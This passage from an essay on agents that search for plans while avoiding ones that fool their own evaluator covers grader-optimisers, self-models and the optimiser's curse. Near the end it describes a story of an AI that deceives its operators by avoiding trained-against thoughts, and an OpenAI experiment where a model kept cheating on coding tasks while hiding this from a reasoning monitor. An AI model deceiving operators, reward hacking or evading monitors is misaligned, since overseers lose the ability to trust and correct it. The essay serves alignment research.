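Most of this evidence concerns how long models think. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, point out that RaM addresses only this question, not what to think about or which method to use. They argue that reasoning systems typically start writing at once and check the result later, without first assessing the problem and choosing an approach. They cite a finding that models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, which reduces accuracy by nearly 20%.

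Their remedy is a monitoring stage modelled on psychological theories from 1979 and 1990. In one of their algorithms, for searching memory, the agent keeps one tally of signs that it knows the answer and another of signs that it doesn't. It stops searching when it has enough evidence and the second tally is at least as high as the first. The confidence it requires in an answer also falls as the search continues, much like Simon's aspiration level.

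Resource-rational analysis would derive such rules by weighing the benefits of thinking against the time and computation it takes, while Oh and Gobet take them directly from psychology. They present the two approaches as complementary and acknowledge that theirs can't explain why an agent should follow these rules instead of others. They report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether a monitoring stage would improve a language model's answers.

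We can learn little from a token count about which plans a model has considered. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, sampling several complete answers, and searching among partial answers. A model can use 10,000 tokens in any of these ways, and even a single line of reasoning may compare several approaches or repeat the same one.

Transcripts give some indication of how well agents use extra time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra used tools and finished on time. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or running a necessary job. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and waited until the time was up.

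According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computation helps most when it produces varied, relevant lines of reasoning and the system has a reliable way to judge them. Without a reliable way to judge them, exploring more lines of reasoning may only produce more wrong answers, as in the best-of-n experiments.

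## Can an agent use a model of itself to avoid plans that would fool it?

A forecast of one's own success is part of a self-model, meaning an agent's predictions about its own thinking. An agent could also predict where its evaluator is likely to be wrong, and keep its search away from plans of that kind. In late 2022 one of the two alignment researchers behind the parable of evaluation-child and value-child argued that intelligent agents will do this of their own accord. His example is an AI that wants to make diamonds, and the argument has four steps:

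1. The agent chooses what to think about next, and this is a decision like any other.
2. The values that steer its other decisions steer this one too.
3. The agent predicts that looking for plans which deceive its own evaluator would lead to few diamonds.
4. It therefore thinks about something else, such as a better way to synthesise diamonds.

The third step relies on the difference between rating a plan and rating the act of considering it. Suppose the agent could imagine a very persuasive superintelligence in such detail that the imagined being would talk it into building one. If the agent worked through this plan, its evaluator would return the highest possible rating. But before it starts, the agent can predict what would happen if it did. It expects a bad outcome and rates considering the plan at, say, −1, so it never runs the plan through the evaluator.

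People make predictions like this all the time. In the researcher's story about value-child, the boy finds his friends at school talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in his maths class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. The researcher also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to change.

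Both of them know their weakness from experience, though. An agent that has never encountered a plan that could completely fool it has to infer that such plans exist and roughly what they look like.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

The researcher thinks of values as many small influences on decisions, which he calls shards. In his view, these influences guide a search but are not what it tries to maximise. For example, someone who likes sweets might reach for them on sight, or plan a trip to get some when hungry and near a shop. Losing one of these habits wouldn't stop them liking sweets. No part of their mind holds a score for sweets that they try to maximise, and a search for whatever triggers the habits most strongly would probably find something inedible.

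He illustrates the difference with two versions of a man called Bill. The first finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, spends a few more seconds on other ideas, and decides not to work out more explanations because he expects that to slow him down. The second only wants to *believe* that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to deceive himself. Both rate plans, but only the second is what the researcher calls a grader-optimiser, an agent whose purpose is to get a high rating. If you offered each man the plan that his own evaluator would rate highest, the second would want nothing else, while the first might be curious about it but would not carry it out.

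A grader-optimiser can try to fool its grader without tampering with it. For example, its goal could be to find the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated highest after thinking about it for a while. The agent can't bribe or drug Einstein now, but it still has a reason to look for arguments that would have misled him.

The researcher accepts that a bad plan can still fool an agent that wants diamonds, just as value-child might ask a friend to operate on his brain. An agent with several values can also mislead itself. Someone who likes luxury might consider buying a gold laptop and argue that the purchase helps the economy and therefore other people. He has shaped that plan to appeal to his altruism, which people usually call motivated reasoning. The researcher expects this problem to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to settle conflicts among its values, but he doesn't show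 how. Since such an agent isn't looking for its own mistakes, he expects most of them to be small, like passing over a good research topic because he was in a bad mood when he considered it.

### A program for the diamond-maker

The researcher also sketched the agent as a short program, which he said left a lot out. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences, and rate them by how well they serve the goal of making diamonds.
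2. Ask a generative model for five possible changes to the current plan.
3. Try the changes in turn, and accept the first one that makes the plan's rating higher.
4. Carry out the plan, and go back to step 2 if there is more to do.

Carrying out a plan may include running a different kind of search, for example through ways to improve diamond synthesis.

As published, the program can't do this. In step 3 it builds the changed plan but predicts the consequences of the old one. The old plan can't get a higher rating than itself, so the program rejects every change and goes on doing nothing. If its predictions vary at random, it will sometimes accept a change it has never rated, because the old plan happened to get a higher rating the second time. Replacing one variable name fixes this error. The program also works through the rest of the five changes after it accepts one, although according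 to a comment in the code it should request new ones.

With these corrections, the program is an ordinary local search. It considers far fewer plans than global optimisation does, and only those that its generative model proposes. But the risk of accepting a bad plan grows with the number of rounds. If one proposed change in 10,000 is a trap that gets the top rating, an agent that examines five changes in each of 1,000 rounds has a 39% chance of accepting at least one trap.

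The program also never predicts what a way of searching will turn up before searching that way, although the argument depends on this prediction. A comment in the code describes step 3 as reflective, but the program just requests five more changes, and for every plan it predicts only what will happen if the agent carries out that plan.

### The missing step

To fill this gap, the agent could start with a few ways of searching, such as adjusting its current plan, looking at what others have done, or rating everything it can generate. It would then rate each method $m$ by what it expects to gain:

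$$W(m) = \sum_{\pi} \hat{P}(\pi \mid m)\,\hat{V}(\pi \mid m) \;-\; \text{cost}(m)$$

$\hat{P}(\pi \mid m)$ is the self-model's probability that the search will end with plan $\pi$. $\hat{V}(\pi \mid m)$ is what the agent now expects that plan to be worth, given that this search selected it.

Suppose the courier could limit her search to routes made up of drives she has done before, and expects to find one that takes 160 minutes. She could instead search every order of stops. She expects the fastest of these to take 150 minutes according to the map, but she knows from experience that such a route has an 80% chance of including a mistake that adds 29 minutes. It would take about 173 minutes on average, so she keeps to the drives she knows.

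If she chose her search by the rating she expected to see at the end, she would compare 150 with 160 and search everything. An agent that always chose this way would pick whichever search misled it most.

The courier could also search every order and then distrust the result, so it isn't obvious why limiting the search would help. Apart from the time and computation it takes, a search can do harm only if the agent won't be suspicious enough of the result once it has seen it. For a mistake on a map, correcting the ratings may be enough. Avoiding the search makes more sense when examining a plan would itself damage the agent's judgement, as with the imagined superintelligence, or when the agent knows that it gets carried away.

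### Rating the search itself

A colleague of the researcher proposed a different account of how an agent could reject a wide search. His agent is loyal to an ideal utility function that it can't calculate, and its evaluator only tries to approximate this ideal. The agent uses the evaluator to rate the plan of searching widely and doing whatever the evaluator rates highest. It knows roughly how its evaluator works, so it infers that some plans would get very high ratings but be bad by the ideal standard. A wide search would probably find one of them. The evaluator therefore gives the wide search a low rating, and the agent doesn't carry it out.

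This requires only general knowledge. If the courier knows that maps usually contain a few mistakes, she can tell that a search through 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders is likely to exploit them, even if she doesn't know which drive is wrong. The account also explains why an agent would want to improve its evaluator. It will adopt a new one if it believes the new one is closer to the ideal.

The researcher liked the account but rejected the ideal utility function, at least as a description of people. He thought people have only their many small influences, with no hidden second set of values, and that these influences are enough to steer someone away from a foolish search. Another participant in the debate said he didn't know what his ideal utility function was, so he couldn't see what it would mean to approximate it. He knew his evaluations could be wrong because he had done things he later regretted and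 had seen propaganda persuade other people. He tried to improve them by looking for patterns in these mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas, and talking to carefully chosen people.

One proposal is to define an error as a difference between how you rate a plan beforehand and how you rate it afterwards. Suppose a friend persuades you that you would like coffee, but you try it and find it disgusting. Your first rating was wrong by your own later judgement, and you don't need an ideal standard to say so. The definition doesn't work well for plans that change your judgement, though. If a plan leaves you addicted, or makes you believe a lie for the rest of your life, you may still approve of it afterwards.

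Whichever account is right, the agent must have some reason to regard its evaluator as fallible. A critic of the argument pointed out that some agents have no such reason. AIXI, for example, pursues only reward, and searching less widely would not help it do better by its own standard.

### Could an outside evaluator have the same safeguards?

The same critic thought the program was an example of what the researcher was warning against, since its planner keeps changing a plan until an evaluator returns a higher number. He asked what would turn it into a grader-optimiser. The researcher answered that a grader-optimiser would judge plans by the ratings its evaluator was going to give them, instead of by how many diamonds it now expected. He later added that a grader-optimiser's generative model would be different too. An agent rewarded for high ratings would have learned tricks for getting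 them and might well propose studying the evaluator's code, while one rewarded for diamonds would mostly propose plans about diamonds.

The critic agreed that the two designs differ, but he wasn't convinced either was safer. He argued that a good outside evaluator could take the same precautions as a sensible agent. A plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond reveals little on its own, but the evaluator could also examine the reasoning that led to it. It could reject any plan to look for flaws in the evaluator, and any plan to make the AI much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

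He also objected that an agent has to get its values from somewhere. A trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI for putting the picture in front of its camera, and so teach it to value pictures. A mother who tries to instil hard work might instead raise a child who values challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A self-model doesn't correct this kind of error. It helps the agent avoid what would be mistakes according to its own values, even if nobody wanted it to have those values.

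The researcher and a commenter who supported him replied that an outside evaluator doesn't remove this difficulty. Developers still have to choose the right evaluator and train the AI to follow it, and the evaluator must then withstand every plan the AI can find. The researcher also noted that an evaluator that sees one plan at a time can't compare its score with the scores it would give other plans. It might score a plan to help at a soup kitchen as 20 or as 0.1, depending on the scale it happened to adopt. The AI could then favour plans that were scored on a generous scale.

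The critic answered that two small errors can be better than one large one, so counting the sources of error doesn't settle the question. The two men still disagreed at the end about how hard each design would be to get right, and neither had experimental evidence.

How often an AI that wants diamonds comes across a flaw in its evaluator depends on the plans it considers. One commenter compared two ways of using the same flawed face detector. If you generate many images with a model trained on photographs of faces and keep the one that scores highest, you will almost certainly get a face, because the model produces little else. If you adjust the pixels directly to raise the score, you may get a meaningless pattern that the detector classifies as a face. The critic similarly argued that replacing the diamond program's generative model with a search for the input that raises the rating most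 would make the program more dangerous, even though the agent's goal would be the same.

### What the agent wants and how it searches

Another researcher thought the argument conflated two claims. The first is about how an agent computes its choices. It does whatever its evaluator favours, as nearly everyone does, since people do what they feel motivated to do. The second is about what the agent wants. A hedonist, for example, has a model of his own mind and aims to produce good feelings in it, while most people aim at things outside their heads. So an agent can do whatever its evaluator favours without having its own feelings as its goal. The argument's author replied that he could find nothing to disagree with.

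But wanting the right thing protects an agent from the optimiser's curse only if it changes which plans the agent considers or how long it searches. The participant who doubted the ideal utility function said that, in his own experience, considering more plans made him more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to find one that fooled him into doing something very bad. He thought he could reduce this risk by adjusting where and how widely he searched, and by improving his evaluations so that he could safely search more widely. But he asked in what sense he would not be a grader-optimiser if he did both and ended up considering a great many plans.

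The author answered that the wide search would still be a by-product of wanting something else, and that such a person would not want to be given the highest-rated plan of all. This describes the person's motives fairly, but a search through the same plans is just as likely to come across a trap whatever the searcher wants.

### Widening a safe region

An agent that considers only familiar plans will miss most of the good ones. One reader asked how it could add new plans safely, and why this should be easier than starting with all plans and forbidding the dangerous ones. The author distrusted prohibitions because a deceptive plan can be designed to satisfy any rule that separates safe plans from dangerous ones, and because alignment researchers had failed to find a good rule in more than ten years. The reader replied that very few people had tried, and he still wanted to know what mechanism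 would make adding plans safe.

An agent could expand the set of plans it considers in small steps and check how each new plan turns out. The courier's 20 stops have 190 drives between them. If she includes one untried drive in each day's route and times it, the map's mistake will delay her by 29 minutes once, and then she will know about it. This works because her worst surprise is a half-hour delay. It doesn't protect against a plan that does irreversible harm the first time, or one whose results take years to appear.

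### Does a smarter agent fall back into the trap?

In an imagined exchange with a sceptical colleague, the author raised the objection that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so an agent that improves itself might bring back the problem it had avoided. He replied that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it, because it would then make fewer diamonds. If it can predict this, it won't make the change. The imagined colleague concluded that the AI would have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. The author agreed in part, but thought the AI would have advantages that human developers lack.

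His critic was less confident, and thought that if people could edit their own brains, several would not be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves, since a person can want to stay sane without knowing which edits are safe.

Another commenter doubted that a mature agent would keep being guided by many small influences. Suppose value-child has to study alone on a tropical island, where his grandmother keeps baking cakes and he can put off the recorded lectures forever. His old habits don't fit this situation, so to get anything done he has to work out what they were for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, and plan for it. The commenter expected highly reflective agents to do this with all their values and end up maximising the result. A kind person might condense "don't kill" and "be a good friend" into a single theory and then do terrible things in its name.

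A supporter of the original argument replied that value-child's existing influences would still determine any decision to adopt an explicit goal. He also thought that few people who start life with such values really abandon them for a theory, because the values make them less likely to do so. This is reasonable evidence about people, but much weaker evidence about an agent that, unlike people, can rewrite its own motives and search very widely.

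### Avoiding a thought and avoiding its result

In 2023 an alignment researcher told a story about an AI whose developers have trained it not to think deceptive thoughts. While working on a hard problem, it keeps running into obstacles that it could remove by misleading its operators. It restates the problem in abstract terms, solves it with general methods, and turns the solution back into actions that mislead the operators, without ever having a thought it was trained to avoid. Deception is useful in that situation, so a good enough problem-solver is likely to find some route to it.

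The diamond-maker is better placed than the AI in the story in one way, because avoiding traps gets it more diamonds, whereas deceiving the operators helped that AI reach its goal. But a rule against particular thoughts is weak in either case. If the courier bans every drive that her map lists as under two minutes, her search will move on to the next largest mistake, perhaps a 40-minute drive listed as 12. She needs to be wary of anything that looks much better than it should.

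In a related experiment reported in 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong enough training pressure, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The training penalised the thought of cheating but still rewarded the result, so the experiment is closer to the story than to the case of an agent that wants to avoid that result.

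### Recognising a trap without looking inside

To avoid dangerous plans, an agent has to recognise them before it examines them closely. It can use signs that don't require a full evaluation, such as how far a plan is from anything it has tried, whether it involves someone with a motive to persuade the agent, and how many candidates the search has already gone through. A rough description is safer to consider than a detailed plan but reveals less, since "take advice from an expert" could mean consulting a good doctor or a fraudster.

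Even an imperfect warning sign can be useful. In the earlier example where one plan in 10,000 is a disaster with the top rating, suppose a quick test catches 90% of the disasters and rejects 5% of the other plans, regardless of how good they are. The share of disasters among the remaining plans falls to about one in 95,000. The agent can now consider about 215 plans instead of 30, which raises the expected value of its choice from 1.14 to 1.73. But like any filter, the test protects the agent only if it uses information the evaluator lacks.

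An agent may also struggle to avoid a thought on purpose. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic told Claude models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated subject. The models' internal activity represented the subject more weakly when they were told not to think about it, but still more strongly than normal. In another test, the researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into the models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. These models could detect only some of their own thinking, though newer ones may do better.

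### When the self-model is wrong

An agent's self-model can be wrong about how often its evaluator fails. The table shows what happens in the earlier example if the agent misjudges how common disasters are and chooses the number of plans that looks best. The true share is always one in 10,000.

| Share of disasters the agent believes in | Plans it considers | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
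| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 225 | 1.74 | −0.30 |

An agent that is too cautious loses 0.45, while one that is overconfident by the same amount loses 1.44. An unsure agent should therefore lean towards caution. If it thinks that one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 are equally likely, it should consider only about seven plans. Overconfidence is also the more likely mistake if agents resemble current language models, which usually overestimate how often they will succeed.

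More experience doesn't necessarily correct the self-model. The courier learns that her map is unreliable when she arrives late, and the coffee drinker learns whether his friend's advice was good when he tastes the coffee. But if a plan fools the agent both before and after it acts, the agent will record the plan as a success, trust its evaluator more on plans of that kind, and search among them more often.
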